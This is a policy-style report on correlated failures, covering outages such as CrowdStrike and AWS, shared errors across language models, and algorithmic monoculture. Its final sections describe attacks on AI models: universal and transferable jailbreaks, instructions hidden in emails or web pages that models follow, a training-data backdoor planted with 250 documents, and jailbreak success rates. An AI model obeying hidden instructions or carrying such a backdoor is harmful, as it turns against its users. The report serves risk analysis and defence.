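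Maersk is also a clear example of why spare copies don't help. It had about 150 copies of the directory that records who may log in to what on its network, each a backup for the others. NotPetya wiped every copy it could reach. Only one survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline.

Separation between networks was the main limit on NotPetya's damage. It looked for computers to infect on the networks it was already in, not across the whole internet, so a company with no link to an infected office was fairly safe even if it ran Windows with the same flaw.

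An AI model does not copy itself from one customer to another in this way. The hospital in Portugal and the bank in Chile send text to the same supplier, but their computers are not connected to each other. AI agents that read one another's messages could pass on an attack, as in Nagaraj and Lee's simulated cascades, but M.E.Doc is the closer parallel. Anyone who takes control of a supplier's update process can reach all of its customers, even if nothing spreads between them.

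### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for signs of a break-in. In July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million of those computers. This was the largest failure of its kind so far, and it involved no attacker.

The program, which CrowdStrike calls a sensor, received two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor itself went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new methods of attack went out separately and much faster. The company regarded these files as data rather than code, and customers could not choose to delay them.

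CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of values. A sensor version from February 2024 introduced a type of description with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no harm for five months because every test, and every earlier file of this type, had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. The file of 19 July was the first to require one. The sensor read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

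This fault stopped the whole computer because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault in most other programs would close only that program. The sensor also loads early when a computer starts, so that malicious software can't load before it. As a result, many machines restarted, read the same file and crashed again before they could download a correction.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. That protected computers that had not yet downloaded the file. On those that had, somebody had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later. More than 97% of sensors were back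 online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation. Recovery took about ten days even though the company corrected the fault in a little over an hour, a delay much like the queue for repair crews in the example of the twenty countries.

The 8.5 million machines that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows computers. But the crash halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, as TechTarget reported, because CrowdStrike's customers often run critical services. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. A regulator applying the 50% rule to security software would have seen no problem with CrowdStrike's share of the world's computers, so market share is a poor guide to risk here, as it is for AI suppliers.

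Differences between systems limited the damage. Macs, Linux machines and Windows machines with older versions of the sensor were unaffected. China was almost unaffected because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. Some of the protection was luck. CrowdStrike sent out the file just after midnight in New York, when many office computers were off, but it was early afternoon in Sydney.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages. Each file goes to a small group of computers first, and the company checks for crashes before sending it to a larger group. If the first group had included only 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the fault would have hit 85,000. Customers can now also choose when and where to install the files.

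Delaying updates is also risky, however. Slammer and NotPetya both hit organisations that had not installed a patch released months earlier, whereas CrowdStrike's customers were harmed because they received an update at once. The pressure to update quickly is growing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that the number of software flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The rise in published flaws may overstate the danger, since the number that need urgent patching has grown much less.

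CrowdStrike's update did so much damage because the company could change every machine at once, but only the customers could repair them. Neither of the usual ways of supplying an AI model has both features. The supplier of a hosted model can undo its own changes, and a customer running an open-weight model decides whether to install updates. The greater risk of a similar failure comes from models that run on customers' own equipment and update automatically, for instance in cars or medical devices.

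### Clouds and networks

Hosted models are more like shared infrastructure, where customers depend on a service that runs on someone else's machines. Two large failures of such infrastructure occurred within a month of each other in 2025.

On 20 October, a fault at Amazon's AWS removed the internet address of one of its databases in northern Virginia. Two automated programs were updating the address records at the same time. One was running late and overwrote a new record with an old one. The other then deleted the old record as out of date, which left no address, and the system could not repair itself. Engineers restored the address after about three hours, but other AWS services that depended on the database had built up a backlog of work, so full recovery took about 14 hours from the start of the fault. In Britain, the fault caused problems with Lloyds Bank customers' accounts and the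 tax authority's website.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up roughly a fifth of the world's websites, failed on 18 November, taking down services including ChatGPT. A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The program that reads the file had a fixed limit on entries and crashed when the file exceeded it. As at CrowdStrike, the fault was in a data file that went quickly to every machine. For a while the system alternated between good and bad versions of the file, so websites recovered and failed again, and the engineers suspected an attack. They had most traffic flowing again after about three hours and everything back to normal in under six.

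In both cases, engineers found the fault and corrected it centrally, so customers recovered without doing much themselves and nobody had to visit 8.5 million computers. The boundaries between AWS regions also helped. Most AWS data centres outside Virginia kept running, although some of their customers found that they relied on Virginia for something they had forgotten about.

The largest such failure since then was in November 2026. Microsoft's email service and its meeting software Teams failed in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows servers that direct traffic to its email service. Lichtenberg adds that the defect had arrived with an update in July. It did no visible harm until 12 November, when planned maintenance had left fewer servers running,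 Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers and North America was at its busiest. These conditions are ordinary, even in combination, but under the extra load the defect made servers stop responding.

The service then automatically moved traffic away from the servers that had stopped. This is sensible when a server fails for a reason of its own, but if the other servers share a defect that appears under heavy load, the extra traffic can make them fail too, in a cascade. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the affected services, even though nothing was wrong with its model.

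Three other large American systems failed in the same six days. The aviation authority stopped all flights for more than four hours, customers of Chase and Wells Fargo could not access their money, and the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network went down. There is no sign that shared software caused these failures, so they don't belong with the cases above. The aviation authority blamed a contractor's maintenance work, Chase had a software bug of its own, and the NSA was doing routine maintenance. Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages, normally records a little more than one large American outage a week. At that rate, chance alone would produce a week with four or more about once or twice a year. Downdetector's research director told Gioino that there was "nothing really linking the outages". Senator Mark Warner suspects that organisations are rushing out patches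 for the flaws that AI tools keep finding, which would be a common cause of a kind, though this is still a guess.

### Failures that nobody notices

All these failures were obvious. Screens went blue, websites returned errors and millions of people complained within the hour. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file after 78 minutes because nobody doubted that something was badly wrong.

An AI model can fail like this too, when the service behind it stops. But it can also keep running and give worse answers without setting off any of the usual alarms. Downdetector counts complaints, and a doctor who reads a fluent summary that omits an allergy sees no problem to report. Staged releases also lose some of their value, because a first group large enough to reveal a crash may be too small to reveal a slight change in the model's judgement.

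Suppose a thousand hospitals each use the same model to write 100 summaries a day, and an update makes it leave out an allergy in one summary in a thousand. Each hospital then gets about one bad summary every ten days. If nurses check one summary in twenty against the chart, each hospital finds a mistake about once every 200 days and probably puts it down to bad luck. Across all the hospitals, the model makes 100 such mistakes a day and nurses catch five. If those five reports go to the supplier each day, it should see a pattern within a week or so. If they stay in each hospital's own files, 19,000 mistakes will have gone uncaught after 200 days.

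These numbers are invented, but in this example sharing a model has an advantage as well as a drawback. If only 50 of the hospitals used the faulty model, there would be a twentieth of the mistakes, but the nurses would catch only about one every four days, and the supplier would need much longer to notice. The advantage exists only if somebody collects the reports in one place, which nobody had to do for CrowdStrike.

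Undoing the failure is harder too. When Cloudflare replaced its oversized file, the websites behind it worked as they had before. Restoring the previous version of a model leaves the bad summaries in patients' records, and they are hard to find because a wrong answer from a model looks much like a right one. The cause may also be harder to identify. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace their failure to a program that supplied 20 values where it needed 21, and they could add a check to prevent a repeat. A model's weights contain no such line to correct, so the supplier has to retrain the model or add a filter, then test whether the fault has gone. Tests at CrowdStrike and Microsoft missed faults for months, even though those faults could stop a computer.

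## Shared flaws and whether different models make the same mistakes

Several countries can be exposed to the same flaw if they use the same model, different products built on one model, or separately trained models with the same weakness. A government can find out whether it shares a model with other countries by asking its software firms. Weaknesses common to separately trained models show up only in tests, and researchers have run many of these since 2025.

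### One model in many products

The hospital in Portugal and the tax office in Kenya share any flaw in the model they both use. Their errors still don't match exactly, because models usually choose words with some randomness and the two institutions give the model different instructions and records. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide supported by the Australian government, lists shared flaws among six main ways in which groups of AI agents fail. It calls this failure "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all go wrong on the same inputs.

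The evidence is less clear when firms adapt one base model to different jobs. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) expected the adapted versions to fail the same people more often than unrelated models would, but their tests with one base model for images and one for text gave mixed results. Linear probing consistently led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning. In linear probing, a developer leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a small final step that turns its output into a decision, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the base model's own weights. Many of today's products send instructions to an unchanged hosted model, which is closer to linear probing, so they may keep more of the shared flaws. But the base models in these experiments were very small by present standards.

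Buyers can't always tell that two products are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other's model family, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the software company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A tax office that used either of these two models as a backup for the other would get almost no protection against wrong answers.

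### Models from different suppliers

These pairs were extreme cases in a comparison of over 350 models. Kim and colleagues used existing records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The records covered 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Helm, a ranking that Stanford runs, and 349 models on about 12,000 questions from a ranking at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

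On the Helm questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong answers.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, though, because exam writers include wrong options that look right, and two unrelated models may pick the same one. The 60% figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often that will happen.

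Having the same supplier made surprisingly little difference. On Helm, two models from one company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy made a much larger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched over 13 points more often, even if different companies had made them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, with a different measure, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They take how often two models agree and subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. They then divide the result by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means the two models are no more alike than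 independent models. The measure also uses the probability that a model gives to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as close. They compared models from different developers so that one company's related models would not produce the trend.

Better models can fail together less often even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together. Both are then wrong on 8.8% of questions. If their successors each get 5% wrong with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 3.1%. Joint failures have fallen by almost two thirds, but the share of one model's failures that the other also has went up from 44% to 62%, so the second model is a less reliable fallback when the first fails.

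### Measurements from 2026

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

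A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k models with average correlation r are equivalent to: k / (1 + (k − 1)r). The nine models are equivalent to 2.2 votes. The result can never exceed 1/r, about 2.6 here, so a hundred more models of the same kind would add less than half a vote. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also make the same mistakes, but less often, and the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 votes.

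Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together, which matters more if twenty countries use twenty suppliers. Suppose three models answer the same four questions and each gets two wrong. If the first model misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, every pair shares one mistake, and all three fail on question 1. If the third model misses 2 and 3 instead, every pair still shares one mistake, but all three never fail on the same question.

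*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. It tested 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. There were also some programming tasks and free-response science questions that every model failed. This almost never happened with multiple-choice questions, perhaps because some model in a large group will pick the right option by luck.

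Whether two models make the same mistakes may depend more on their type than on their supplier. In a test where models chose the better of two answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. This low correlation favors using an open-weight model as a fallback, but the open-weight models were less accurate on this test. The pattern was also weaker on a second set of questions, where the Gemini models were about as correlated with each other as the open-weight models were.

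A lower correlation may not prevent many shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims and estimated from their internal activity which claims each model treated as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the models' internal activity, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two models fail together also depends on how often each one fails, and a less similar model may be less accurate.

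The structure of models' answers may be a better guide to their independence than the supplier's name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together. Two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated texts. Models whose answers had less structure in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the relationship was modest. When the researchers chose groups of five models whose answers had less structure in common, the groups' majority votes produced about 10% fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable groups.

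### Forecasts of world events

A test on real events is useful because exam questions are far from what governments ask. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting competition website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some random variation.

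The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so everyone's error is negative or zero when an event happens and positive or zero when it doesn't. If half the events happen, two people who write down random numbers between 0 and 1 will have an error correlation of 0.75 without sharing any bias. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

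Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus forecast just before the launch with the one about three months later. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. Once he accounted for that, he found no significant sign that the models had influenced the forecasts.

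That is weak reassurance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It compared people's forecasts from early 2023 with answers from models released later, so the forecasters could not have consulted those models. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. An official with an hour to write a briefing might rely on a model more than these forecasters would.

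### Why separately trained models err alike

The most common explanation is shared training data, since suppliers all draw on much the same public web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which models from four suppliers answered questions about 300 writing systems, such as which direction people write them in. The models erred in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts, which the paper attributes to the web text they had in common. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus were overconfident about roughly the same topics as the models are now, which hints that the models learned human biases. But that comparison covers only five topics and could easily be chance.

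Similar methods may also lead different models to make the same mistakes. Leading models have the same basic design, and suppliers train them further on human ratings of their answers, which may reward the same habits in each model. Errors can also spread from one model to another through AI-generated training data. Human experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one model label the examples that another learns from, as Goel and colleagues describe. If the first model labels a dangerous drug combination as safe, the second may learn the same error.

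Some of the similarity may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that knows the subject will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors, so faulty tests alone could make better models look more alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) names flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and two Claude models often chose the same wrong answer. The sample was tiny, since GPT-4.1 and one Claude model both missed only 15 questions, and GPT-4.1 and the other both missed 14. Each pair chose the same wrong option on ten.

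But flawed or difficult questions probably don't explain all of the shared errors. Kohli estimates that difficulty accounts for 13% to 34% of the gap between the nine models' joint accuracy and what independent models would achieve, depending on the set of questions. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the sentence pairs, so the models seem to share a bias toward that answer.

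No study has separated these causes, so anyone choosing a second supplier can't tell how much it would help. Another model with the same training data won't help much if the shared mistakes come from the web, but it may help more than the studies suggest if they come from the tests.

### Two employers and three candidates

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and never breaks down.

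Suppose two employers each want to hire one of three candidates, who from best to worst are Ana, Bruno and Clara. Each employer can rely on its own reviewer or buy a ranking from a supplier that gives every customer the same one. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes a reviewer half as likely to produce that ranking. The supplier's algorithm is slightly more accurate, with each wrong pair making a ranking 2.15 times less likely.

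| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Chance with a reviewer | Chance with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Bruno, Clara | 0 | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Bruno, Ana, Clara | 1 | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| Ana, Clara, Bruno | 1 | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| Bruno, Clara, Ana | 2 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Clara, Ana, Bruno | 2 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Clara, Bruno, Ana | 3 | 4.8% | 4.1% |

The algorithm puts Ana first 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a reviewer, so an employer that uses it makes a better first choice. But with separate reviewers, a new reviewer assesses Ana if the first employer passes her over, and the second employer then misses her 27% of the time. With the shared algorithm, the second employer uses the same ranking that already put somebody above her, and misses her 32% of the time. The chance that nobody hires Ana therefore rises from 11.6% with separate reviewers to 12.9% with the shared algorithm.

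Each employer still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both buy it, and on average both end up with worse staff than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, some algorithm with this effect exists however good the reviewers are. One condition is that an employer hiring second does better when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. The other is that when two equally accurate rankings have different favourites, the favourite on either list is on average better than its runner-up. Some ways of modelling mistakes don't meet these conditions, and in one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

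The loss is usually small. If Ana is worth 3 to an employer, Bruno 2 and Clara 1, the average total falls from 4.48 to 4.47. In one of the paper's examples the loss is about 4%, but the average candidate in that example is worth nothing to an employer, so the total is small to begin with. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the reviewers, everyone gains from sharing it.

Kim and colleagues tried something similar with 20 real models, which ranked real CVs against job descriptions. Among employers that used AI, those that all used one randomly chosen model hired the worst staff. The best results came from using the latest model from each of five companies. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their higher accuracy more than made up for it.

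### People whom every system fails

Averages like these can hide the fact that some people are rejected by every system. Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome homogenization and measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of loan applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 0.1% of applicants would be wrongly refused by all three. If the actual share is 1%, the ratio is 10.

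Dividing by the expected rate keeps accurate systems from scoring well just because they make few mistakes, since those mistakes could all fall on the same people. But a high ratio can still mean little harm, because ten times a very low rate is still a low rate. In experiments on three datasets, training the systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers chose applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. If they all used one model with a fixed ranking, 75% would get none. When each employer picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants were probably rejected correctly because they were unsuitable for the job.

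### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written the most thorough reply to the critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the objections to having every employer use the same algorithm and concludes that the practice is less of a problem than people think.

They find the worry about exclusion unconvincing. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even with a shared algorithm, someone the first employer rejects may be the best candidate left for the second. Critics also fear that a shared algorithm could shut out a whole ethnic group, since a single algorithm is more likely to be biased than all 90 separate ones are. But separate algorithms can leave people out without any bias, for instance when every employer ranks the same person second and has a different favourite.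 Which arrangement is worse for a group depends on the assumptions made about the algorithms, and bias in a single algorithm is easier to find and fix. A shared algorithm would not necessarily reject the same people every year either, because a good one responds to new qualifications and recent work.

Another objection is that people have less control over their prospects when they can't learn from one rejection and do better elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would take account of things people can change, while separate algorithms favour those who can send many applications. People might also put more effort into tricking an algorithm that every employer uses. But they could also try to trick one employer's algorithm, and a shared algorithm that averages several scores is harder to trick.

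They take objections about information more seriously. Many separate judgements contain more information than one, so separate algorithms beat a shared algorithm of the same quality. They reply that real algorithms already make similar mistakes, which shrinks this advantage, and that employers have a reason to look for good candidates whom the shared algorithm wrongly rejects. A shared algorithm could also combine all the separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combination did best, separate algorithms came close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

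They call the last objection perhaps the most compelling. A shared algorithm that underrates something after a few bad results may never try it again, and then nobody learns that it was good. They prove that, given enough time, separate algorithms are more likely to find the better of two options. The problem is smaller in hiring, where two employers can't hire the same person and so have to try others. Large online platforms also already experiment on purpose. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one. Combining them again solved most of the problem, but they admit this may not be practical.

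### From job applicants to hospitals and banks

Much of this defence relies on there being a fixed number of jobs, each going to one person. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Patient safety isn't limited in this way, because if a model leaves an allergy out of a summary in Portugal, no patient elsewhere gets a better summary. Their reply about exclusion therefore doesn't apply to hospitals, though the point that one algorithm is easier to check and fix still might.

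Kleinberg and Raghavan's result and the measure of outcome homogenization both apply when several systems assess the same case. This happens in some critical systems. A suspicious payment passes through the sender's bank and the recipient's, several countries' regulators review the same drug trial, and allied intelligence agencies may study the same satellite images. If they all use one model, the second check is less useful. But most patients' notes and tax letters go through only one system, so a patient in Portugal gains nothing if a hospital in Chile uses a different model.

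The error studies also give every model the same questions, while hospitals in different countries see different patients. If their models all overlook the same rare allergy, the mistakes will harm patients at different times of the year, and countries will still be able to help each other. Many countries would fail at once only if they faced the same unusual input at about the same time. A new virus with misleading early symptoms or a market panic unlike anything in the training data could cause this. Forecasting is the most direct case, because many governments ask the same question in the same week, such as whether a war will spread.

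None of these studies measured failures in a working hospital, bank or power system, so the β in the earlier calculations can't be estimated from them. But they make it hard to justify setting β to zero just because countries use different suppliers. How often a shared weakness causes trouble everywhere at once depends on how often the same trigger reaches everyone. New viruses and market panics are rare, but an attacker who finds an input that many models mishandle can send it to twenty countries on the same day.

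## Attacks that work against every user of a model

Attackers can search well in advance for inputs that a model mishandles. Anyone can open an account with a supplier and try thousands of inputs on the same weights and safeguards that a hospital in Portugal and a bank in Chile use. An input that works from the attacker's account will probably also work against the hospital and the bank, unless their own software adds a check.

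Suppliers can't close every gap in a model's defences in advance. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no model generalises perfectly from those examples, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. Suppliers therefore add filters, which have the same limitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the filters on its Fable 5 model. The first takes little compute and looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. It passes what it finds to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Every customer's requests go through the same filters, so an attack that gets past them for one customer will usually work for the others.

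### Who each kind of attack reaches

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few similar ones, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of requests. Both kinds normally work for anyone with access to the model, but they work on another supplier's model only if it has a similar weakness.

The victims of a jailbreak are usually not the supplier's other customers. Criminals with one account can use a jailbroken model to help write ransomware, then attack a hospital that has never used AI. The number of countries harmed depends on what the criminals do with that help, and hardly at all on the supplier's market share. The main exception is software open to the public, such as a bank's chatbot, which a stranger could jailbreak to attack the bank itself.

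An attacker can target a model's users by hiding instructions in an email, document or web page. A model that reads the text as part of its work may follow the instructions as if they came from its user. Instructions hidden in a letter to Kenya's tax office reach only that office, but the same text on a popular web page reaches everyone whose AI reads the page, whichever supplier they use. It harms only those whose model follows the instructions, and the damage depends on what the AI is allowed to do. A tool that drafts letters can do less harm than one that pays refunds.

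Poisoned training data works more slowly. An attacker publishes documents, hoping that a supplier will collect and train on them. If the attack succeeds, the flaw is in the weights, so it reaches every user of the model and every downloaded copy. The same documents can also affect several suppliers' models, because suppliers collect much of the same public web data.

### 250 documents

In 2025, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, tested the common assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which gets harder as the data grow. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The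 training data included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Attacks with 100 documents did not work reliably.

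Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and these models were much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the supplier's data cleaning. Anthropic, for instance, removes duplicates and filters the data it collects. But the result matters for correlated failure because a poisoned model behaves normally until the phrase appears. Ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw, and the attacker could then send the phrase to systems in many countries at once.

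### Whether attacks transfer between suppliers

An attack transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. The best-known early evidence is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues used an automatic search to find text that bypassed the safeguards of open-weight models. They then tested the text on hosted models whose weights they couldn't see. It worked for more than 80% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5, about half on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% on Claude 2. One of the open-weight models was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why the attacks worked so well on OpenAI's models.

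Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when attacks transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both treated the same harmless prompts as close in meaning. An attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two were more similar. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but no very similar pair had weak transfer.

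Researchers trained some models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. Attacks developed on the imitator worked better on the original after this training, even though the training data included none of the original's responses to harmful requests. Suppliers that train models on one another's outputs may therefore unintentionally share weaknesses. Fable 5 has filters meant to detect this kind of copying.

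Jailbreaks can also transfer between models of very different sizes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) shows a jailbreak made for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that also worked on a model with 125 million. The paper also examines whether defenders could use transfer to their advantage by running a suspicious request on a small model before it reaches the large one. In the other direction, a September interview summary in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no success rates.

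An attack on one generation of a model can also work on the next. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the new model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

The best-protected models are now much harder to jailbreak than the rest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. If attacks transferred freely between suppliers, the four results would have been much closer together. Most of the strong evidence for transfer comes from open-weight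 models or from hosted models that are now years old, and attacks today must also get past filters that differ between suppliers.

A low attack success rate gives only limited protection against someone who keeps trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries on Astra or 12 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others and a supplier can close the account of someone who keeps failing.

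Differences between models make some attacks easier and limit the damage from others. A criminal who wants help with ransomware needs to jailbreak only one supplier's model, so having more suppliers with different flaws helps the attacker, much as it does in the trust attacks that the Cornell workshop described. But differences between models protect customers against hidden instructions, because instructions that only one model follows harm only that model's users.

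### Anthropic's account of Fable 5

The most detailed public record of a model's defences is for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The US government blocked it three days later over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no supplier could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and thought somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to keep customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks.

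In the tests described in the system card, a public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private contest drew 2,000 attempts and produced none. An automated attacker built on one of Anthropic's own models got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyberattack tasks, compared with 57% for the older Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

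A real attack might test the model harder than the contests did. The public contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5. Participants couldn't fully automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filter blocked them.

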